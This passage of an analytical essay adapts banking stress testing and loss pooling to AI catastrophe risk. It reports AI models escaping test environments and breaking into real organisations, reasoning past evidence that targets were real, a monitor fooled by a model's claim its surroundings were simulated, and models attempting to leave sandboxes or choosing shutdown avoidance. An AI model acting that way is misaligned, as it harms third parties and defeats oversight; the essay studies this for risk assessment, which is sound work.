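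A second difficulty is that AI developers have no equivalent of a capital ratio. Banks can convert bad loans, trading losses and lower income into the same unit, so 110 very different banks could aim for the same target and know when they had reached it. A developer might measure how often its model refuses dangerous requests, how many test events its monitor misses and how well the model performs on a biology benchmark. These figures cannot be added together, and there is no agreed threshold for failure.

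Developers would therefore have to define their targets by describing events, and a company that chose its own event could pick one that its safeguards handle well. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the events itself, perhaps one each for cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control. But it would have no equivalent of the ECB's crisis data for deciding how severe the events should be. It could borrow a figure from the law, such as California's threshold of $1 billion in damage, but that figure was a political decision and isn't based on the size of past AI disasters.

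The regulator should also change the events regularly. Some banks have improved their results in ordinary stress tests without becoming much safer, because they knew roughly what scenario to expect. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gives an example in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). In the late 2010s, some US banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but in a real downturn they would have become too expensive to keep renewing. An AI developer could similarly train its monitor to catch the planted events in a familiar drill without making it any better at catching new ones.

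### What could stand behind the results?

A stress test is useful only if someone is prepared for a bad result. Judge's banking case study for Microsoft, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, explains why US regulators were willing to run rigorous public stress tests in early 2009, during a financial crisis. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to provide capital to any bank that failed the test and could not raise enough from investors. Without such a tool, regulators hesitate to publish results that might start a panic.

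The regulators tested 19 institutions and told ten to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine found private money within six months, according to Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time. The tenth, Ally Financial, took government money. Tarullo (2024), in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing*, adds that the terms of the Treasury's main fund were relatively unattractive, which gave banks a reason to look elsewhere first. The public money made the results credible even though the banks hardly had to use it.

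The ECB's ban on assuming government support is consistent with the public money available in 2009. The ban applied during the test, so banks could not use a rescue to make their losses look smaller. The 2009 money was available to repair a weakness after the test had measured it. A test of AI developers would need both a strict rule about what they may assume and a plan for those that do badly.

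Money alone would not be enough for AI, because a developer that fails a stress test may lack a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build, whereas a failing bank lacks capital, which investors or a government can supply. The regulator would need the power to suspend the developer's model, and specialists who could help fix the problem. Hospitals and companies that relied on the model would need an alternative. Public loans might cover some of the developer's lost income, on terms poor enough that no company would plan to depend on them. A developer would have a strong reason to hide weaknesses if rivals could take its customers during a suspension, so the regulator would have to hold those rivals to the same test.

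Publishing the results is also riskier than publishing bank stress test results was in 2009. The main danger then was that investors and depositors would lose confidence in a weak bank, and new capital could restore that confidence. A detailed account of how an AI developer's safeguards could fail might help someone defeat them, and the developer could not make that information secret again. The regulator could publish which developers had failed and when they must fix the problem, but show the detailed account only to reviewers who need it.

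## What can shared incident data say about a catastrophe that has not happened?

A reverse stress test traces how a failure could happen, but it doesn't estimate how often it would. Banks get some of their frequency estimates from shared loss records, so a bank that has never lost €100 million in a systems failure can look at the records of banks that have. AI developers have no catastrophes to share, but they do have lesser incidents. In 2026, several reported that their AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests.

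### How banks pool their losses

ORX, an industry association, runs one of the main pools. According to ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*, more than 80 banks take part, and the pool holds over a million losses worth more than €500 billion. Members submit data four times a year, and ORX checks it and then gives every participating bank the anonymised records. Banks use the records to compare themselves with their peers, to write and check scenarios and, according to ORX, to model capital.

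The records are comparable only if every bank defines a loss the same way. ORX's *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2011) let members keep their own definitions internally but required common ones for the data they submitted. Much of the difficulty is in classifying losses that could fit more than one category. If a borrower lies on a loan application and then defaults, one bank might call it fraud and another a bad loan, and only the first would submit it to the pool. ORX updated its rules in *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025), which some non-members also use.

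Banks also need to know the smallest loss that the pool accepts. The typical threshold is €20,000, according to Operational Risk Intelligence's *Working with ORX Data*, an anonymous guide for analysts. Suppose a bank has four losses, of €5,000, €15,000, €30,000 and €150,000. The average is €50,000, but a €20,000 threshold excludes the two smallest losses and raises the average to €90,000. For this reason, the supervisory form in *Reporting on Own Funds and Own Funds Requirements*, an annex to EU reporting rules, has a box for the threshold a bank applied.

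A small bank has to scale a large bank's loss before using it in its own risk model. Suppose a bank with ten times the small bank's income lost €10 million. The equivalent loss for the small bank is €1 million if losses grow in proportion to income, but €5.6 million (10 / 10^0.25) if they grow only with the fourth root of income. An analyst can choose between such rules by comparing losses at banks of different sizes, but shared data may leave out a bank's size because it helps to identify the bank.

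The bank must also check whether other members' losses resemble its own. It can compare the two sets where both have plenty of data, say between €20,000 and €1 million, and test whether they differ by more than chance would explain. A high-street bank might then leave out losses from trading businesses it doesn't have. But the bank joined the pool to get data on large losses, and a match among small losses does not show that the large ones match too.

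### What exists for AI

Anyone building an equivalent for AI would start from a mixture of public databases, legal reports and private exchanges.

| Source | What it collects | Who sees it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Events in press reports, which editors write up | Everyone | Active |
| OECD incident monitor | Events in news coverage, with AI-written summaries | Everyone | Active |
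| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | Applies to signatories |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | State officials | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
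| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Threats and vulnerabilities that members choose to share | Members | Sharing agreement announced in March 2025 |

The legal reporting duties look the most promising because they leave developers less choice about what to report, though lawmakers wrote them mainly for serious harm. In California, developers must report a model that escapes control if it causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody would probably not qualify. The EU Code covers more, including serious cybersecurity breaches, but the reports go to the AI Office, so outside researchers cannot count them.

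### One fault at several developers

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model was doing an exercise to find hidden information on a fictional company's network. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and it broke into a real organisation's systems.

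Meta confirmed a similar incident on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). On 18 September, Google confirmed three incidents from May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). By then Anthropic had found its fourth case. That makes eight incidents at three developers, all in tests that involved the same outside evaluator, Irregular. Irregular regards the breaches at these companies and at OpenAI as a single issue, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

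A database therefore needs a rule for what counts as one event. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, because four of the runs involved attacks on the same company. In another run, the AI model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. An analyst could fairly count one fault, four incidents, seven runs or more than 15 affected systems.

The public databases also double-count incidents. Four OECD entries cover the same break-in by a Meta AI model, so anyone counting entries would count it four times. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no actual damage occurred and lists the harm as reputational. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes the same event, on the same day, as harm to property. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026)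 and *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) combine it with incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Incident dates can also mislead. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1649* (2026) relies on three press reports and gives the day of Meta's announcement as the date of the incident. The database's editors list Anthropic's fourth case under September 2026, although Anthropic says it happened in January. A graph of these dates would show a wave of break-ins in late summer because that is when developers started looking, even though several had happened months earlier.

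**Missing denominators** are a bigger problem, because a count of incidents means little without the number of opportunities. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, or one in 23,500. After that search missed the January case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found seven, or one in 69 million. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, and neither is the one a forecaster wants. The larger search included huge numbers of tasks unrelated to hacking. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which an AI model had a live internet connection, instructions to attack something and no working safeguards, but those runs are much harder to count.

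**Selective reporting** also affects the record. Google felt that its incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reports that the company's reasons were that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. That rule is defensible for public disclosure but bad for a shared database, because it removes the near misses. In an August letter about Meta's break-in, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations for such tests.

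A database also cannot rely on victims to report the missing incidents. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a MIRI essay by a former refinery engineer, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that nobody notices until they need it. These intrusions were hidden failures until the developers searched for them.

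The worst AI incidents may even be the most likely to go unrecorded, whereas a bank's largest losses are usually the hardest to overlook. Anthropic tested whether the system that reviews its transcripts afterwards would have caught the case it considers most worrying, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. With that reasoning removed, the system flagged about half.

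**Weak attribution** is a problem in most cyberattacks because investigators struggle to tell whether the attacker used AI at all. In these incidents the developers have transcripts, but it is unclear whether to blame the AI model or the test environment. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. A database that recorded only the July explanation would now understate the models' role.

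OpenAI's part is even harder to classify. Reuters reported that the company's AI agent reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, which is not the fault Irregular describes. Sabin mentions additional OpenAI incidents, so the two accounts may refer to different events. In another case, from the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions without any misconfiguration. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

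### What a shared record would need

Developers could avoid most of these problems by agreeing on a common form, as the banks did. It would include:

- one identifier for the event and another for the underlying fault, so that readers can see when several incidents share a cause
- separate dates for when the event happened, when somebody found it and when the developer published it
- the version of the AI model, and which safeguards were off
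- the number of comparable runs, including those in which nothing went wrong
- how the event came to light, whether through a monitor, a later search, a victim or a journalist
- which safeguards failed, which held and how far the event went
- the confirmed harm, the suspected harm and any later corrections

A developer can fill in all of this without explaining how its AI model broke in.

Anonymity would be harder to arrange for AI developers than for banks. One loss among 80 banks may be difficult to trace, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a short description could identify the company. An independent body could hold the full records and publish only the coded version. Anthropic has already agreed to something similar for its own incidents, and is giving METR, the evaluation group, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. A permanent pool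 would need that access at every developer, and would have to keep the records even if a developer closed.

### From precursors to catastrophes

Suppose the developers had such a pool. It would still contain no catastrophes, but it would contain precursors, which are lesser events that could have grown into a catastrophe had further safeguards failed. The calculation is simple:

catastrophes per year = precursors per year × chance that a precursor escalates

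If developers record six precursors a year and experts put the chance that each one escalates into a catastrophe between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the risk of catastrophe is between about 0.6% and 6% a year. This is much more informative than the upper bound of 63% from three years without a catastrophe. But nearly all of the improvement comes from the experts' range for escalation, which the six precursors do not test.

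More incident data would narrow the estimate of how often precursors happen, but not of how likely they are to escalate. If precursors happen independently at a constant rate, six in one year are compatible with a long-run average of between 2.2 and 13 a year, at 95% confidence. Sixty in ten years would narrow that range to between 4.6 and 7.7. The range for escalation would still be tenfold, and would account for most of the remaining uncertainty.

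The two factors must also refer to the same unit, either a break-in or a fault. Suppose each of the eight break-ins had a 1 in 100 chance of escalating, and the outcomes were independent. Together they would have had a 7.7% chance of producing a catastrophe (1 − 0.99^8). An analyst who counted the shared fault as a single precursor, but kept the 1 in 100 chance per break-in, would get 1%.

Selective reporting can cause a similar error. Suppose there are 50 harmless incidents and one harmful one, and developers publish the harmful one but only ten of the others. The true chance that an incident is harmful is 1 in 51, but in the published record it is 1 in 11. Multiplying either chance by its own count of incidents correctly gives one harmful event. But multiplying the 11 published incidents by the 1 in 51 chance from the complete logs gives about 0.2 harmful events instead of one.

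### Breaking down the chance of escalation

Nuclear engineers use event trees to estimate how likely a precursor is to escalate. An event tree is a diagram that starts with the precursor and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. Jackson and colleagues trace the method's first large-scale use, alongside fault trees, to a 1975 study of US reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since used the same idea to calculate how likely each of a number of real events at power plants was to lead to reactor core damage.

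For a break-in during a test, the tree might have four branches, with invented probabilities:

| Condition | Probability, if the earlier conditions hold |
|---|---|
| The AI model carries on despite signs that the target is real | 50% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 20% |
| The system it has reached controls something critical | 5% |
| The damage becomes catastrophic | 10% |

The product is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. With six precursors a year, the risk is 0.3% a year.

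Developers can test some of these numbers. One of Anthropic's AI models stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, which an incident record would show as a success. Anthropic then reran the model many times from the same point, and it stopped in only about 5.5% of the runs. Replacing the 50% in the table with 94.5%, the share of runs in which it did not stop, raises the yearly risk from 0.3% to almost 0.6%. The result comes from one moment in one transcript, so it may not apply to other incidents, but it shows how misleading a single good outcome can be. Developers could test the second condition with drills.

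The last two conditions depend on the world outside the developer, and nobody can rerun that world to measure their probabilities. If each probability could be three times higher or lower, the original estimate of 0.3% could be anything from 0.03% to 2.7%. An event tree is still useful because it shows which numbers a developer has measured and which it has guessed.

### Do frequent small failures predict rare large ones?

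Data on one kind of failure can help predict rarer failures of the same kind. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that a small test would miss. A developer might try 1,000 harmful requests before release and see the AI model refuse them all, while users later send millions. A request that the model refuses once might still succeed one time in 10,000.

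They therefore estimated each request's probability of success, p, instead of recording only whether it worked once. They then looked at how p rises among the riskiest requests as the number of requests, n, grows:

log(1/n) = a × ψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

Here, only one request in n has a probability above p. The researchers estimated a and b from the ten riskiest requests in the test and extended the line to larger values of n.

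Suppose the riskiest request in 100 works one time in a million (10^−6), and the riskiest in 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in requests, so the riskiest request in 10,000 would work about one time in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one time in 60.

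The team tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They made most of the forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 requests, then checked the forecasts against much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the requests in the test, not only the riskiest.

| What they forecast | Average error, their method | Average error, log-normal curve |
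|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the riskiest request | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of requests that succeed more often than a set limit | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 requests) | 20-fold | 300-fold |

A few very bad misses account for much of the 50-fold error. The forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and these were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

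The researchers also gave an AI model multiple-choice questions under different instructions to test whether it would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal curve. Developers most need a forecast when no instruction in the test has pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases, the researchers' forecasts were off by 14 points and the log-normal curve's by 18.

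This is outcomes analysis of a rare-event estimate, which is unusual in AI. But Jones and colleagues drew the test and the later requests from the same source, and nobody adapted the requests to get around the AI model's refusals. They also extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions of requests a day. Even a perfect forecast would give only the frequency of a dangerous answer or choice, which is the number of precursors in the precursor calculation. The chance of escalation would still have to be estimated from other evidence.

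Anthropic's investigation suggests that a forecast for one kind of failure is of little use for predicting another. Its researchers measured how often AI models in training noticed a rule and then justified working around it, usually with minor consequences. They also placed the models in simulations, including one modelled on the 2026 incidents.

| AI model | Mild rule-bending late in training | Severely harmful act in the simulated hacking exercise | Attempt to leave a simulated test environment |
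|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of mild rule-bending and by far the highest rate of severe harm, so a developer that used mild failures as its warning sign would have ranked its most dangerous model as the safest. A low rate of one serious failure did not mean a low rate of the other either. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its environment, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. Four AI models are too few to establish a pattern, and their training tasks differed. Anthropic says only that the connection between the mild and severe behaviour is unclear.

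The likely explanation is that the failures have different causes. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed real and simulated surroundings and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Extrapolating from its other tests, however many runs it had, would not have shown how its models behave in that situation. Pooled records of break-ins could help developers forecast similar break-ins. To estimate the risk of a biological attack, they would need separate records of its precursors, such as failed attempts by people who had used an AI model, and an estimate of how often those attempts could have succeeded.

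## What if the catastrophe has no precedent?

The events that worry people most, such as an epidemic that somebody starts with an AI model's help, have never happened. An event can be unprecedented in three ways, and banks are better prepared for some than for others.

| Kind of event | AI example | What banks use |
|---|---|---|
| It has happened, but not here | A developer's AI model has never broken out of a test, though rivals' models have | Pooled incident data; upper bounds from clean records |
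| People have imagined it, but it has never happened | An AI-assisted attack kills millions of people | Scenario workshops; reverse stress tests |
| Nobody has imagined it | No example is possible | Nothing designed for it |

Banks' methods are strongest for events that have already caused losses at other banks, because those losses are evidence. For events with no precedent at any bank, they depend on judgment, and that judgment failed in the financial crisis of 2007–08.

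### The crash that banks had imagined

American house prices had last fallen nationwide in the 1930s, long before banks sold securities built from subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit). The risk models for these securities relied mostly on data from years of rising prices and tended to assume that borrowers in different regions would rarely default together.

Analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers had considered a national fall in house prices before it happened. In August 2005, they published a scenario called "meltdown", in which prices fell by 5% a year for three years. They gave it a probability of 5% and expected it to cause losses of about 17% on subprime mortgages. Prices eventually fell by roughly a quarter, nearly twice as far as in the scenario. Lehman had kept adding to its property investments, and went bankrupt in September 2008.

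Events with a 5% probability sometimes happen, so the crash doesn't prove that the analysts' probability was wrong. But their worst case was too mild, and writing it down did not make the bank prepare for it.

### Adding imagined events to the estimate

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses the Lucretius problem, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. Someone with this habit treats the worst event on record as the worst that could happen.

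They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". An event moves from the third group to the second when somebody thinks of it, and to the first when it happens. Waiting for every danger to occur would take far too long, so they propose deliberately imagining new events in repeated rounds.

In each round, an agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or part of a government, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. The story sets out who does what, and in what order, and includes at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. (In the US terrorism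 data call, insurers estimate only the damage.) The agency adds these estimates to its estimate for events that have already happened, publishes the result and starts another story.

Carpenter and his co-authors separate the writers from the underwriters because a frightening story can seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who did not write the story can give it a very low frequency, and the writers are free to include events that an insurer would find hard to price.

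The mathematics compares this procedure with an analyst who relies on history. For each type of catastrophe, expected yearly loss is the frequency, λ, multiplied by the average damage, ξ. The analyst notices an imagined type only with probability π, so on average the analyst's estimate falls short by:

shortfall = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

For instance, past types of event might cost $2 billion a year. If underwriters think an imagined catastrophe would happen once in 500 years and cost $500 billion, it adds $1 billion a year to expected losses, for a total of $3 billion. An analyst with a 30% chance of noticing it would estimate $2.3 billion on average, and one who used history alone would estimate $2 billion. Both would also understate how much losses could vary. Speculating helps most in the early rounds, and its advantage shrinks if the analyst gradually gets better at noticing dangers without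 help.

### Does imagination beat history?

This result is weaker than it looks because the formula measures the analyst's shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, not the true value. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the analyst cannot estimate imagined losses better than the underwriters. When they allow for errors in the underwriters' damage figures, they assume that these average out to zero.

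If the underwriters' frequency is ten times too high, the imagined catastrophe truly adds $0.1 billion a year, and the true total is $2.1 billion. The procedure's estimate is $0.9 billion too high, while the estimate from history alone is $0.1 billion too low. In general, adding an imagined catastrophe brings the total closer to the truth only if the amount added is less than twice the true amount. Experts on AI catastrophes are far less precise than that. In the forecasting tournament, the two groups' median probabilities of extinction differed by a factor of eight.

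A regulator might still prefer the higher figure, since preparing for a disaster that never comes may do much less harm than ignoring one that does. But that difference in harm does not make the estimate more accurate.

To justify separating writers from underwriters, Carpenter and his co-authors must also assume that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined calamity grows, so that the wildest stories get the most reliable correction. The opposite seems at least as likely, because underwriters have the least experience of the largest losses. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the procedure can produce a false alarm that an analyst who ignored the story would have avoided.

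The basic model makes two further assumptions when it adds up the stories. It treats catastrophes as independent, although the researchers accept that real ones may cluster, for example after attackers discover a new method. The stories must also describe separate events, because including ten versions of the subway attack would count much of the same risk ten times.

Nobody has yet run the full procedure for AI, and even many rounds would leave some events unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues do not model those events, and they warn that people who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not imagined.

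To estimate roughly how many scenarios are missing, a reviewer could use a method that biologists use to count animals. Two teams would list scenarios independently. If one lists 20, the other lists 25, and ten appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25 / 10, or 50. The teams have found 35 between them, so about 15 are missing. That estimate is probably too low, because both teams will think of the obvious scenarios first. The method also gives no probability for the missing scenarios, so it can't show how far existing risk models understate the total risk.

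### When the calculation may be wrong

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's finance chief said the bank had seen price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If prices followed a normal distribution, a single such day would have a probability of about 3 in 10^138. An error in the risk model is a far more likely explanation.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this reasoning to catastrophes. A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability has two parts:

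P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a team calculates a 1 in a million risk of catastrophe, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million, and roughly ten of the 11 come from the possible flaw. If the team refined its calculation and got 1 in a billion, the total would fall only to about ten in a million.

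A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where a dosing error can kill a patient, about 1% to 2% of the drug doses given contain one.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three places where an argument can fail. The calculation may contain a slip, such as the mix-up between imperial and metric units that cost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999. The model may leave something out. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear bomb neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Or the underlying theory may be inadequate. Before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the Earth, Lord Kelvin calculated that the planet was 20 to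 40 million years old.

A safety study for a particle collider in New York shows how hard flaws can be to find. Physicists calculated that the chance of the machine producing matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers found a flaw in the study's reasoning about what the Earth's survival so far could prove. Correcting it lowered the upper limit on the risk to one in a trillion.

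A flawed safety argument therefore doesn't mean the danger is high. The result depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and his co-authors consider the hardest of the three numbers to estimate.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 2 | 501 in a million |

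When the calculated risk is almost zero, a flaw can't mean that the true risk is much lower, although in general a flaw could just as easily mean a lower risk as a higher one. One objection to the argument is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is perfectly safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

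They also accept that their own paper may be wrong. If their method raises a reported risk from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million, the estimate should still rise to about 1 in 10 million even if there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, answers a similar objection by pointing out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The flaw in the example would make almost no difference to a calculated risk of 3%, but the argument does apply to a developer that reports a very small risk. Today's AI risk models rest on so many guesses that a 1 in 10 chance of a serious flaw seems optimistic. If the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is 1 in 100, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of 1 in 1,000, and a calculated risk of 1 in a million would provide little reassurance.

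A second argument can help if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and either would be enough to show that the risk is 1 in a million, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in a million. The total risk then falls from 11 in a million to about 1 in a million. An AI developer might argue separately that its model cannot help with a biological attack and that its safeguards would block attempts to get such help. But if the same team tested both claims with the same methods, one mistake could undermine both.

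### Testing the familiar parts

An unprecedented event can still consist of familiar steps. Engineers, for example, divide a reactor accident into smaller failures they have observed. Jackson and colleagues caution that this method works only when engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI. Researchers can still test some of the steps that a risk model does include.

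They do this with uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model's help and others attempt it without. The largest in a biology laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading AI models, with certain safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

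The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

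AI users did better on some individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A risk model could use that range instead of a guess about how much AI models of that time helped novices in the laboratory.

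The trial also tested expert judgment, because Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict its result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast of success | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

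The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. The trial is a weaker test of forecasts of uplift, the ratio between the two groups' success rates. The overall forecasts imply that AI would make success about 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's confidence interval.

In the DNA task, 56 participants with AI appeared to have asked for the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most lacked the manual skill. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues later checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate at the manual stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The AI models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer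 make several of those mistakes. Anyone who built a risk model on the manual-skill explanation would have mistaken a temporary weakness in AI for a lasting barrier.

### What the tested parts leave out

The size of the uplift from AI depends on which step of an attack researchers measure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based tasks. A comparison of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. A team that used these results to multiply the attack's overall chance of success by five would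 be assuming that laboratory work improves as much as planning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies and recommends measuring uplift separately for each stage and type of user.

Small trials may provide little evidence even about the step they test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices used either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi. If one novice in ten could succeed, a group of ten would still contain no successes about 35% of the time.

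Even a large trial covers only part of a scenario. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did separate tasks rather than one project from start to finish. One co-author, writing for METR (2026), notes that the trial directly addresses only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work. A trial of expert teams designing something new would be much harder to run.

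Better evidence about one route to catastrophe does not change the risk from the others. Suppose a developer puts the yearly risk from novices at 0.2% and the risk from skilled insiders at 0.3%. If a trial leads it to halve the novice estimate, the total falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. The trial adds no support for the insider estimate, and the total still excludes any route missing from the risk model.

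The forecasters seem to have reasoned in a similar way. After they learned that novices with AI had succeeded about a fifth as often as they predicted, their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues defined such outbreaks to include laboratory accidents and deliberate releases by anyone, so much of the risk may never have depended on novices. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, their median rose to only 0.7%.

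Researchers also choose what to test from the scenarios they already have. A developer could run a good trial for every step in its risk model and still learn nothing about a route to catastrophe that nobody had written down. The developer should mark the untested steps in its published list of scenarios so that outsiders can look for what is missing.

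## What changes if nobody is left to absorb the loss?

Banks sometimes fail because they badly underestimated a rare loss. Supervisors can accept this because others remain to cover the loss and learn from it. An AI catastrophe could be a terminal event, after which nobody is left to do either.

### Why supervisors let banks fail

Sam Woods, then head of the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, explained in a 2023 speech why regulators do not aim for zero failures. The banking system's assets were about 20 times its capital, so a 5% loss on those assets would wipe out the capital. Governments could prevent every failure only by banning nearly all risk-taking by banks or rescuing each bank that got into trouble. Regulators instead try to keep failures rare and to stop one bank from bringing down others.

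When a bank fails, its owners lose their capital first. The authorities can then make its long-term lenders bear further losses, and can sell, restructure or close the bank. Its customers can move to other banks, and supervisors can find out what went wrong.

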